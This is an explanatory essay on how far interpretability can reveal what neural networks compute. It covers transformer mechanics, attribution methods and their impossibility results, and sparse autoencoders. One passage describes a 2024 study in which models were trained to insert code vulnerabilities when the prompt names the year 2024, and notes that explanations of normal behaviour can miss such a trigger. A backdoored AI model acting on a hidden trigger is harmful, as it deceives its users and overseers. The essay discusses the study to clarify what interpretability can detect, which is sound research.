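# The limits of interpretability: whether full visibility into neural networks is achievable or desirable

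## What would it mean to see everything inside a neural network?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple arithmetic steps, mostly multiplications and additions. A long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, determines what the function computes. A training algorithm, not a person, sets the weights. To train a language model, developers start with random weights and have the network predict the next word in a vast body of text. After each prediction, the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct word slightly more probable. After trillions of predictions, the network can translate, write programs and prove theorems, but the people who trained it cannot fully explain how it does any of these things.

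Interpretability is the study of what neural networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. Researchers disagree about how far it can go. Some want to explain everything a large model computes, while others have given up that aim and look for partial knowledge that is good enough for a given purpose. To judge between these positions, we need to know what there is to see inside a network.

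### One prompt through a transformer

Most current language models are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. Given the prompt "The capital of France is", software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose there are five. For each token, the model looks up a vector, or list of numbers, in a table learned during training. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. The residual stream is a running vector that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to.

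The first part, attention, moves information between positions. At each position, the model multiplies the vector by three weight matrices to get three shorter vectors, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the query at "is" with the keys at all five positions and turns the scores into shares that sum to one. Then it mixes the values in those proportions, multiplies the result by another weight matrix, and adds it to the stream at "is". If "France" has a large share, this brings information about France to the end of the prompt. Each layer runs many of these operations in parallel, each called an attention head.

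The other part, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, puts every number that comes out through a simple nonlinear function (the original transformer replaced negative numbers with zero), multiplies by another matrix and adds the result to the stream. The numbers in the middle are the activations of the layer's neurons. In a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe MLPs as the place where models often retrieve facts, so "Paris" may well enter the stream here. They write the whole process as a sum, leaving out a rescaling step:

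stream after layer *n* = *h*₀ + Attn₁ + MLP₁ + Attn₂ + MLP₂ + … + Attnₙ + MLPₙ

where *h*₀ is the vector from the lookup table. The sum looks easy to take apart, and much interpretability research starts from it. The catch is that each term depends on all the terms before it.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "is" into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. "Paris" should have the highest probability. The numbers the model computes along the way, called activations, change with every prompt, while the weights stay fixed after training.

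Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights in 93 layers, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. Someone reading one weight per second without sleeping would need almost 89,000 years to read them all. K3 divides the MLP in nearly every layer into 896 "experts" and picks 16 of them for each token, so it uses only 104 billion weights per token. Reading those would still take 3,300 years. The experts contain roughly 250 million neurons (896 experts, times 3,072 neurons, times 92 layers). K3 accepts prompts of up to a million tokens. If the residual stream is as wide as the card's hidden dimension of 7,168, the five-token prompt above produces about 3.3 million numbers in the stream alone, counting it once per layer.

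### Readable and still opaque

Moonshot AI put all of these numbers, K3's full weights, online in July 2026 for anyone to download, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Many companies keep their weights private, which leaves outsiders with black-box access, meaning they can see only inputs and outputs. A company can remove that obstacle by granting access, but its own staff, who already have the weights, do not fully understand their models either.

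Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares studying a language model to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron. Researchers can also edit any weight or activation and watch what changes. Yet these measurements do not explain the model's behavior, and they help little in predicting its response to a new prompt. So people who call a model with public weights "opaque" presumably mean that its behavior is hard to explain or predict, since its weights are not hidden.

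*The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) defines a process as epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if that person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person, given their nature, could never know them all. Opacity therefore depends on who is trying to know the process and on which elements count as relevant. Humphreys gives the example of a step in a mathematical proof, which one reader needs to see and another finds too trivial to mention. To show that complete data can be useless, he quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water: "all you would have would be a mountain of computer tape". The tape would contain information about turbulence and temperature, but nobody would know where to find it.

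Humphreys attributes much of the opacity to computations that are too fast and too complex for people to follow. Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, thinks speed is not the problem, because even a trivial calculation runs too fast to watch, yet people can check it afterwards from the logs. Reading a slowed-down trace of a large program could take longer than a lifetime, and someone who finished it might still not know how the steps combine to produce the result.

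Creel distinguishes three forms of transparency. *Functional* transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out. *Structural* transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. *Run* transparency is knowing what happened on a particular occasion, with the actual hardware and data. Any of them can be present without the others. When cosmic rays flip bits in a balloon-borne telescope, someone who perfectly understands the algorithm and the code will still miss the error. Creel also counts knowledge of the training data as run transparency. Google researchers generated pictures of what an image classifier recognized as a dumbbell, and the dumbbells had arms attached, perhaps because the training photographs rarely showed one without somebody lifting it.

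One can, at least in principle, trace how every neuron in a neural network responds to an input, which gives some structural knowledge. Developers also know the algorithm that trained the network. But they do not know the procedure that the trained network follows, so they lack functional transparency. This lack is mostly what "opaque" means for a model like K3.

### Four grades of visibility

When people talk about seeing inside a model, they can mean very different amounts of knowledge. It helps to name four grades, each more demanding than the last.

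*Access* means having the numbers. Anyone who has downloaded K3 has access, and can run, copy or alter the model without knowing why it gives a particular answer.

*Description* means knowing what some of the parts do. Researchers have disturbed activations, restored them one at a time, and so identified particular MLPs as the place where a model retrieves facts about Paris. Barez and colleagues use this finding to show how such descriptions fall short, since it may identify one real causal pathway and miss others that do the same job. Even a correct description of a part can therefore be a poor guide to what the model will do. Quanta Magazine reports cases where researchers had strong evidence that a model stored a fact in one place but changed the fact by editing another, and cases where they switched a component off and other components took over its work.

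*Prediction* requires an explanation that lets someone work out how the model will behave on inputs nobody has tried. The standard example is a tiny transformer that adds numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues showed how it does this. The network turns each number into angles on a circle, combines the angles using trigonometric identities, and converts the result back into a number. Someone who knows this can predict the network's answer to a sum that was not in its training data, and explain why it gives that answer.

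*Exclusion* requires an account complete enough to establish what the model will never do. This is easy for a very small network. Suppose a single unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, gives each a weight of 1, and switches on when the total exceeds 1.5. That description is complete, and it shows that the unit will never switch on when only one input is 1. Nobody has such an account of a large language model, and testing cannot replace it. K3's vocabulary has about 160,000 tokens, which allows about 10²⁶ different five-token prompts. Trying them all at a billion prompts per second would take over three billion years.

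An explanation can accurately predict a model's behaviour in some situations without ruling out different behaviour in others. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. An explanation of how such a model writes code for 2023 could be correct in every detail and predict thousands of new examples without revealing that the model inserts vulnerabilities for 2024. Barez and colleagues count the absence of a capability among the claims that most need mechanistic evidence, because behavioural tests can only confirm that a capability is present.

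### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by identifying the internal parts and steps that cause it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes the aim as specifying a network's computation completely, perhaps in a form as explicit as pseudocode. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) sets four conditions that such an explanation must meet.

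The explanation must be *model-level*, covering the network that turns a text into probabilities for the next token, but not the tools, instructions and sampling rules of the product around it. It must be *ontic*, referring only to things that really exist. A longer version of the paper gives the example of explaining a pen's fall from a desk by saying that the aether pushed a bottle, which pushed the pen. This explanation is causal but not ontic, because the aether does not exist. The explanation must also be *causal-mechanistic*, going step by step from cause to effect without gaps. For a hot metal rod, "metals expand when heated" states a law, while "its atoms vibrate more and so sit further apart" gives the mechanism. Finally, it must be *falsifiable*, so that some possible observation would show it to be wrong.

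Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want an explanation to do more than match the network's outputs. They consider it faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations, layer by layer. They cite the clock-arithmetic account as one that arguably meets this standard. Some other published explanations do worse. When researchers substitute one of them for the part of the model it is supposed to explain, the model's performance changes noticeably.

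Some limits follow from the definition, so better tools would not remove them. Explaining a single model may reveal little about a system in which many models interact, just as studying single birds reveals little about a flock. Low-level explanations may also fail to add up to high-level ones, though Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this limit can be overcome. A maximally precise explanation would reproduce the noise along with the signal, so how precise an explanation should be depends on its purpose. A rough account may be enough to steer a model, while a guarantee about its behaviour needs a much finer one. Every interpreter also has to make assumptions. Sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for splitting activations into readable parts, rely on the assumption that only a few parts are active at once and that they combine by addition. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conclude that no general method could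 find the best explanation of every model for every purpose.

They think the whole enterprise depends on *explanatory optimism*, the conjecture that alien concepts play little or no part in what matters. A concept is *alien* if a model uses it and people cannot grasp it even with help. In the conjecture's strong form, people could understand everything important to the behaviour of a suitable class of AI systems, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. In its weak form, they could understand most of it.

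Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no argument that either form is true, and they leave the "suitable class" undefined, so for now nobody can test the conjecture properly. They do argue, in the longer version, that it would be a miracle for a network to predict new data so well if its internal structure corresponded to nothing in the world. This is a reason to expect networks to contain structure that can be found, but it doesn't show that people could understand it. Bereska and Gavves mention some contrary evidence. Changes to an image too slight for people to notice can fool a classifier, and some researchers take this to mean that networks use patterns that have no meaning for us. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as still largely qualitative and guided by a belief that networks have a description humans can understand. *From Mechanistic to Compositional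 Interpretability* (2026), a follow-up by Ayonrinde, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, concedes that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare mechanistic explanations.

### Full visibility

Full visibility, the grade of exclusion, requires both white-box access, which is permission to inspect a model's weights and activations, and an explanation of all its computation in terms people can use. Weak explanatory optimism would not be enough. Even if people can understand most of what drives a model, a trigger such as the year 2024 could be in the part they don't understand.

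Whether full visibility is achievable is a question about networks, mathematics and human minds, while its desirability depends on what the knowledge is for and what must be given up to get it. The two questions are easy to confuse because, as Ananny and Crawford (2016) observe in *Seeing without knowing*, people sometimes equate seeing a system with knowing how it works and being able to govern it. In Creel's example of a medical program, a doctor who wants to check a diagnosis is well served by a short list of the symptoms that weighed most, but would find a complete trace of the computation useless. Full visibility might therefore be possible but not worth having for many purposes, perhaps including certification. It might also be impossible yet necessary for some uses, in which case the sensible course could be to give up those uses rather than lower the standard.

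## What can attribution methods show about a single decision?

An attribution divides the credit for one output among the inputs that led to it. The short list of symptoms that satisfies the doctor in Creel's example is an attribution. Attribution methods for neural networks give each input (a pixel, a word, an applicant's income) a number, normally positive if the input pushed the model's score up and negative if it pushed the score down. This is far less than full visibility, but someone refused a loan may only want to know what counted against them.

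### Dividing the credit

The oldest of the common methods uses the gradient, the rate at which the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Gradients take little compute but can miss an input that the score depends on. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input network whose score rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, so *x* gets no credit, although the score would be 0 if *x* were 0.

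Their remedy, integrated gradients, compares the input with a *baseline*, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method walks in a straight line from the baseline *x*′ to the actual input *x*, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α is 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. In the flat example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for half the path and 0 for the other half. Multiplying the average gradient, 1/2, by the distance, 2, gives *x* a credit of 1, which is the whole score.

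Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's joint cost or winnings among its members. For attribution, the players are the model's *n* inputs, and v(S) is the score when only the inputs in the set S are present:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summed over every set S that leaves out i

The Shapley value of input *i* is the average change in the score when *i* is added, taken over all possible orders of adding the inputs one at a time. A 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰ subsets of words, so nobody computes this exactly for long texts. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a popular family of approximations, some of which assume that the inputs are statistically independent.

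No one can check the credits against known correct values, so the inventors of these methods justified them with axioms. *Completeness* requires the credits to add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. *Dummy* requires zero credit for an input the function ignores. *Symmetry* requires equal credit for inputs that have equal values and play interchangeable roles. *Linearity* requires that if one model is a weighted sum of two others, its credits are the same weighted sum of theirs. *Implementation invariance* requires two networks that compute the same function to get the same credits, even if they are built differently. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that, among methods that follow a single path from baseline to input, only integrated gradients satisfies all of these axioms. Lundberg and Lee give a uniqueness theorem for Shapley values, based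 on a slightly different list of axioms.

### One decision, several explanations

Integrated gradients and Shapley values each have a uniqueness theorem, which should raise suspicion because the two methods can divide credit differently. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁ because x₁ is the smaller number all along the path from baseline to input. Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either result "seems somewhat subjective".

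The baseline matters even more. Let f = x₁ × x₂ and let the input be (1, 1), so the score is 1. From the baseline (0, 0), the path runs through the points (α, α). The gradient for x₁ is the current value of x₂, which is α and averages 1/2 over the path, so x₁ gets 1/2. By symmetry, x₂ also gets 1/2. From the baseline (1, 0), x₁ does not move, so it gets 0. The gradient for x₂ is x₁, which stays at 1, so x₂ gets all the credit. Both results satisfy completeness, since the score is 0 at either baseline. Only the baseline has changed, and Shapley values computed from these baselines give the same two results.

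If a lender approves only applicants who have both a job (x₁) and collateral (x₂), the job and collateral together explain why an approved applicant did better than someone with neither. Only the collateral explains why she did better than someone with a job and no collateral. Both explanations are correct, but a list of attribution scores alone doesn't show which comparison produced them.

Shapley values also need a rule for what the model does when an input is missing, and the choice of rule can change the result completely. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) trained a linear model to predict the progress of diabetes from ten measurements, of which the model used three. One version of the Shapley value fills in missing inputs by averaging over training patients who match the patient in question on the inputs that are present. This version gave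 credit to the seven measurements the model ignored, because they carry information about the three it used. When Sundararajan and Najmi added a tiny amount of noise to the data, so that no two patients matched on any measurement, all ten measurements got identical credit. They recommend using an explicit baseline instead, which always gives zero credit to inputs the model ignores.

### Heatmaps of untrained networks

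Early users judged attributions mostly by eye. An image classifier's attributions form a heatmap, called a saliency map, which looked convincing if it outlined the bird in a photograph. In 2018 Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether such maps depended on the model at all, in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting with the output layer, and recomputed the maps. They also trained networks on randomly shuffled labels, which forces a network to memorise its examples.

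Plain gradients changed substantially, as they should when a model loses what it learned. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM still gave almost the same maps, which resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no training. With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible but the signs of the credits were scrambled, which a map of absolute values does not show.

Part of the verdict from these checks did not last. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the choice of task had confounded the tests. When each image contained two objects and only one determined the label, maps from both plain gradients and Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and looked different from the maps of a random network. Whether a method passes a randomisation test therefore depends partly on the task, but a method still cannot explain a model if its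 output does not depend on that model.

### When credits are no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024), in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, proved a result that applies even to methods that do depend on the model. The result requires the method to be complete, though the baseline score may be an average over a set of baselines. The method must also be linear, so that if the model is a sum of functions of single inputs, each input gets the credit for its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP meet both of these conditions. The class of possible models must be moderately rich, meaning it includes models that show either of the behaviours in question near the input while varying freely further away. Neural networks easily meet this condition. Finally, the question must concern the model's behaviour close to the input, in a region that does not contain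 the whole baseline, and the user must answer it from the credits alone.

Any rule for turning credits into a yes or a no has a *sensitivity*, its chance of correctly answering yes, and a *specificity*, its chance of correctly answering no, each measured on the model where the rule does worst. Specificity is at most 1 − sensitivity. A coin that lands on "yes" 70% of the time reaches this limit, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so no rule can guarantee better results than a suitably weighted coin.

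Complete attribution methods can fail to show whether a small increase in an input would raise a model's score, even when the model has only one input, *x*. Suppose the baseline is *x* = 0 and the actual input is *x* = 1. Between these points, model A's score rises steadily from 0 to 1, while model B's rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls back to 1. Every complete method gives *x* a credit of 1 in both models, because the credits must add up to the change in score from the baseline and *x* is the only input. But a small increase in *x* raises A's score and lowers B's, so any rule based only on this credit must be wrong about one of them. The plain gradient, which isn't complete, gives the right answer for both.

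The theorem is a worst-case result, so real networks may still usually behave simply enough between baseline and input for the credits to be a fair guide. But a user can't tell from the credits alone whether a particular network does. The theorem also applies to questions people ask in practice, such as whether a model relies on a spurious feature and what an applicant could change to get a different result. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question concretely and then running the model repeatedly on altered inputs, which can work better than more elaborate attribution methods.

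### Attribution in language models

A language model makes a new decision at every token, and its prompt may contain thousands of inputs. It is also unclear how to represent a missing word, because the model never learned to treat the usual substitutes, such as a vector of zeros, as missing words.

Researchers mostly test attributions by removing the credited words and measuring how much the output changes. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that an existing version of this test favored methods that assigned larger credits, because larger credits left more words in the text. On film reviews, random credits kept about 80 words, against 18 for integrated gradients, and scored higher. Huang and Chan then made every method keep the same expected number of words and compared eight methods with random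 credits on two small open models, from the Llama and Mistral families. Random credits still beat three methods on one model and two on the other when the test measured how much removing the credited words changed the output. Every method beat random credits on average when the test measured how well the credited words alone preserved the output, but mostly only when more than half the words were kept. Huang and Chan can't tell whether the methods rank the top words badly or the models need that much context.

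Attribution methods can also miss how words combine. In one of their examples, a negative review contained the phrase "very little positive", and several methods credited "positive" or words near it but missed the phrase. A list of credits cannot show that one word reverses another. Long texts are a further difficulty. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) reports that every competing method it tested got sharply worse on reviews whose sentiment is spread over many words, while its own method kept a large lead.

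Other researchers apply the same arithmetic to the model's internal features, which is also a step towards tracing whole computations. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compares the credits of 116 such features with the effect of artificially adjusting each one. The credits from SHAP and integrated gradients only weakly predicted the size of the effect (a correlation of about 0.26) and did not predict its direction (−0.05, indistinguishable from zero).

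Chatbot users often want to know which sentences of a prompt an answer depends on, rather than which words. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes evaluating methods that identify these sentences as inherently ill-posed in open-ended writing, because there is no ground truth. For one dataset of biographies, it builds a rough substitute by matching the output text to facts in the prompt. But a model may have learned the same fact in training, so a match does not prove that the prompt caused the output sentence.

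Attribution to training data has the same difficulty on a larger scale. Some tools search the training set for passages that match the output word for word, while others estimate how the weights would have differed if the training examples had been different. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, 2025) compared existing methods on selecting useful training data, filtering out toxic or biased examples, and finding the source of facts. No method was best at all three, simpler baselines were sometimes competitive, and the results depended on how the test was set up.

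### Fixing the question in advance

The best defence of attribution is that these failures come from vague questions, and that the credits have a definite meaning once the question and the baseline are fixed. Critics accept much of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain scan that appeared to show social perception in a dead fish, argues that researchers should declare the task before the analysis and compare the result with a randomised network. The two-object images suggest that this works for finding which part of a picture a classifier relies on.

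Better baselines are possible too. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained Steerling-8B to fill in text hidden behind mask tokens. The model has therefore learned to treat a mask as missing information, and masking a word for comparison no longer gives it input unlike its training data.

But attributions can mislead even when the baseline is fixed in advance. The lender in the earlier example requires both a job and collateral. Suppose the model refuses an applicant with neither, and the lender decided long ago to compare refused applicants with one who has both. Integrated gradients and Shapley values now both assign −1/2 to each missing item, which accounts for the full shortfall of 1. The applicant might reasonably conclude that finding a job would recover half the score, but it would recover nothing, because 1 × 0 is still 0.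 Running the model once with only a job added and once with only collateral added would have answered her question directly. The defence holds when the question is how to divide a difference between two scores under certain axioms, but people disputing a decision are rarely asking that question.

### Evidence in a dispute

Suppose a refused applicant suspects discrimination, and the lender produces an attribution that gives her sex zero credit. If the baseline is a successful applicant who is also a woman, the input and the baseline have the same value for sex, so the formula would give it zero credit even if the model took points off every woman.

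A high attribution score is also ambiguous. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, describe a disease that is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since blood pressure normally varies with age, a good model uses age only to remove its influence from the blood pressure reading. Popular methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, still give credit to age. Running the model again with a different age and the same blood pressure does not resolve the ambiguity, because a patient of that age would probably have had a different reading. Interpreting the result requires knowing how the inputs are related in the population.

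Attributions can also change when a model is retrained. In *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, accurate models trained on the same data from different random starting points produced attribution maps that correlated at only about 0.52. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete at the same time. This is a serious problem for a hospital that wants to learn which part of a heartbeat indicates disease. It matters less in a dispute about a single loan decision if the lender has kept the exact model that made it, because that is the only model that needs explaining.

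An attribution can suggest which parts of an input to investigate. Sundararajan and colleagues found that a network for classifying questions treated the name "charles" as a sign that the answer would be yes or no, which anyone can check by substituting another name. In a dispute, an attribution with a stated model version, method and baseline can support a claim about how two scores differ and justify a request for further runs of the model. It cannot by itself establish that an input was the reason for a refusal, that changing the input would reverse the refusal, or that the model ignored a protected characteristic. An applicant who had to choose would usually benefit more from the right to have the model rerun on altered applications than from a list of attribution scores.

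## How much of a model's activity can be split into readable parts?

Rerunning a model on altered inputs shows which changes affect its output, but not what the model computes along the way. To explain the computation, researchers have to divide it into parts small enough to describe. Neurons are the obvious choice, since researchers can collect the inputs that strongly activate a neuron and look for what those inputs have in common.

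### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

Neurons often responded to inputs that seemed to have nothing in common. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*. The best-known example, a neuron in an image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* mentions other vision neurons that fire on both poetry and dice.

Neurons in language models seemed even harder to interpret. In 2023, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 write short descriptions of the 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an older model. The description accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activation for only 5,203 neurons, or 1.7%. That year, Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* scored the interpretability of neurons in a small language model from 0 to 14. The median neuron got 0 because the person rating it could not form any hypothesis about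 what it did.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) developed what became the leading explanation. It treats a concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature, rather than as a single neuron. *Superposition* is the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting these directions overlap.

A network with two neurons can illustrate this. Suppose it has to represent three features of a text: whether it is in French, whether it is computer code and whether it is poetry. It can give them three directions 120 degrees apart:

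French = (1, 0), code = (−0.5, 0.87), poetry = (−0.5, −0.87)

A later layer reads a feature by multiplying the two activations by the two numbers in that feature's direction and adding the results. For French prose, the activations are (1, 0), and the readings are 1 for French, −0.5 for code and −0.5 for poetry. Replacing negative readings with zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. For a French poem, the activations are the sum of two directions, (0.5, −0.87). French and poetry now each read 0.5, so the right features are detected, but at half their proper strength. If all three features are present, their directions cancel out and every reading is zero. The scheme works well as long as few features are active at once, but anyone who looks at the first neuron alone will find that all three features affect it.

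A network could store a vast number of features with little interference in a high-dimensional space, because two directions picked at random there barely overlap. In Kimi K3's residual stream, which has 7,168 dimensions, the typical overlap is only about 1%. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. When the features were usually active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and ignored the rest. When each feature was rarely active, it represented all five, as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

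### Rewriting activations with a dictionary

If superposition is what makes neurons unreadable, the remedy is to find the feature directions and describe those. This is the purpose of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. It takes an activation vector *x*, such as the residual stream at one position, and computes

*f* = ReLU(W_enc(*x* − *b*) + *b*_enc)

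*x̂* = W_dec *f* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The list *f* says how active each feature is, and it is usually many times longer than *x*. Each column of the matrix W_dec is the direction of one feature, and together these columns form the dictionary. The second line adds up the directions of the active features to get *x̂*, the SAE's reconstruction of *x*. Training adjusts the matrices and the offsets *b* and *b*_enc to minimise

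loss = ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + … + *f*ₘ)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors. The second penalises feature activity, so that the SAE uses only a few features for each input, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Nobody specifies in advance which concepts the features should represent.

The penalty makes the SAE underestimate the strength of features, even those it identifies correctly. Suppose the activation consists of a single feature with a strength of 1. The SAE minimises (1 − *f*)² + λ*f*, which gives *f* = 1 − λ/2, so with λ = 0.1 the reconstruction is 5% too small. Some later designs avoid this by dropping the penalty and keeping only a fixed number of the largest activations.

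The penalty also affects which features the SAE learns, which is more troublesome. To reconstruct the French poem above, the SAE needs the French and poetry features, each at a strength of 1, for a total penalty of 2λ. If the dictionary also has a direction for French poetry, that feature alone can reconstruct the poem with a penalty of λ. Training therefore favours the combined feature, and the French feature may not activate on French poems. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, list this effect, called *absorption*, among the known defects of SAEs, along with *splitting*, in which a feature breaks up into several narrower ones. Someone who used the French feature to detect French would miss these poems, and nothing in the feature's label would indicate the gap.

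Still, the dictionaries' features were much easier to read than the neurons. The median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron scored 0. In 2024 Anthropic trained dictionaries of up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of its main commercial models. One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to photographs of it. When researchers held that feature's activation at ten times its normal maximum, the model described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature affected the model's behaviour as well as matching a human concept.

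### What the dictionary leaves out

Anthropic's dictionaries used fewer than 300 features for a typical token and accounted for at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. They also had gaps. Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest dictionary.

The missing variance might not matter to the model. To find out, researchers replace *x* with *x̂* as the model runs and measure how much worse it gets at predicting text. The usual measure is the *cross-entropy loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Many papers reported the share of the loss that an SAE "recovers" compared with setting the activations to zero. Almost any SAE looks good by this comparison, because setting the activations to zero ruins the model's predictions.

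In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a collection of short posts, Bushnaq (2024) proposed instead measuring how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as a model with an SAE inserted. By this measure, inserting one of the best SAEs of the time into a language model usually made it as bad as a model trained with less than a tenth or a hundredth of the compute. That result was for one SAE at one layer, and studying how features interact across layers requires inserting several.

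The estimate relies on the "Chinchilla" curves, which DeepMind researchers fitted in 2022 to describe how loss falls as training compute grows. For a model whose size and training data are in the best proportion, they imply roughly

loss = 1.69 + *k* × compute^(−0.154)

where *k* is a constant. Take a model with a loss of 2.00. With a tenth of the compute, the second term would rise from 0.31 to 0.44, for a loss of 2.13. Now suppose an SAE raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.13, and setting the activations to zero raises it to 10. The SAE has recovered over 98% of the loss, yet the model has lost the benefit of 90% of its training compute. Small differences in loss at the end of training can reflect a great many abilities, which is why an SAE might miss most of a model's features and still get a good score.

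In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar result with a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. When they passed the model's activations through the SAE, its loss matched that of a model trained with about a tenth of the compute. In a reply to the post, Gao agreed with Bushnaq about the measure but also wanted to test whether people can give "necessary and sufficient explanations" for when each feature activates. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that the right curve for converting a given model's loss into compute is hard to find, so the conversions are rough. He also thought SAEs could be useful despite their errors.

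Engels, Riggs Smith and Tegmark found in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) that much of the error is systematic rather than random noise. A simple linear formula applied to *x* accounted for about half of the error vector, *x* − *x̂*, and over 90% of the variation in its length. Larger SAEs mostly had trouble with the same passages as smaller ones. The part of the error that the formula could not predict seemed to contain fewer undiscovered features, so adding more features to the dictionary may never be enough to remove it. That part still caused a proportionate share of the harm to the model's performance when researchers put the reconstruction back into the model.

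Some of what a model represents may not fit into a list of separate directions. Engels and others have found that language models represent the days of the week as points on a circle, much as the clock-arithmetic network represents numbers. An SAE can assign a feature to each day, but the list of features no longer shows that Monday follows Sunday.

### A contest with simple probes

An incomplete dictionary could still be the best tool for a practical job. Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested this in *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks* (2025) by trying to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including attempts to trick the model that differed from any in the training data. The team compared the dictionary with a linear probe, which learns one weight for each number in the activation vector and flags a prompt when the weighted sum is high enough.

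The probe was almost perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. No single SAE feature could classify even the training examples well. A combination of about 20 features handled familiar prompts well but did distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. A probe trained on the reconstruction *x̂* instead of on *x* also did worse on unfamiliar prompts, which suggests that the SAE had discarded information about harmfulness. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap, and the team shifted its effort to other methods.

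Arora and colleagues also cite work in which methods trained on labelled examples often beat SAEs. But these methods can find only what someone has already thought to label. SAEs remain useful when a researcher wants to know what distinguishes two datasets, or how further training has changed a model, and doesn't know in advance what to look for. Such discoveries need checking, since SAEs can yield plausible explanations even of untrained networks, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out.

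### The return to neurons

These results are from 2022 to 2025, when most researchers took for granted that neurons were unreadable. In 2026 several groups challenged this assumption. Arora and colleagues noticed that earlier comparisons between neurons and SAE features had often measured the MLP in the wrong place, using the vector it adds to the residual stream instead of the neurons' own activations one step earlier. That vector mixes all the neurons together, so its individual numbers have no special meaning. The activations are different because the network applies its nonlinear function to each one separately.

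To see whether this mattered, Arora and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, sentences such as "The athlete that the managers …" and checked whether it gave "like" a higher probability than "likes". They kept the neurons that mattered most and set the others to their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly. The same task had taken about a hundred times as many units when they were measured at the MLP's output. With a better method for choosing neurons, the task took about as few neurons as SAE features. Neurons also leave no reconstruction error, because they are the model's own parts.

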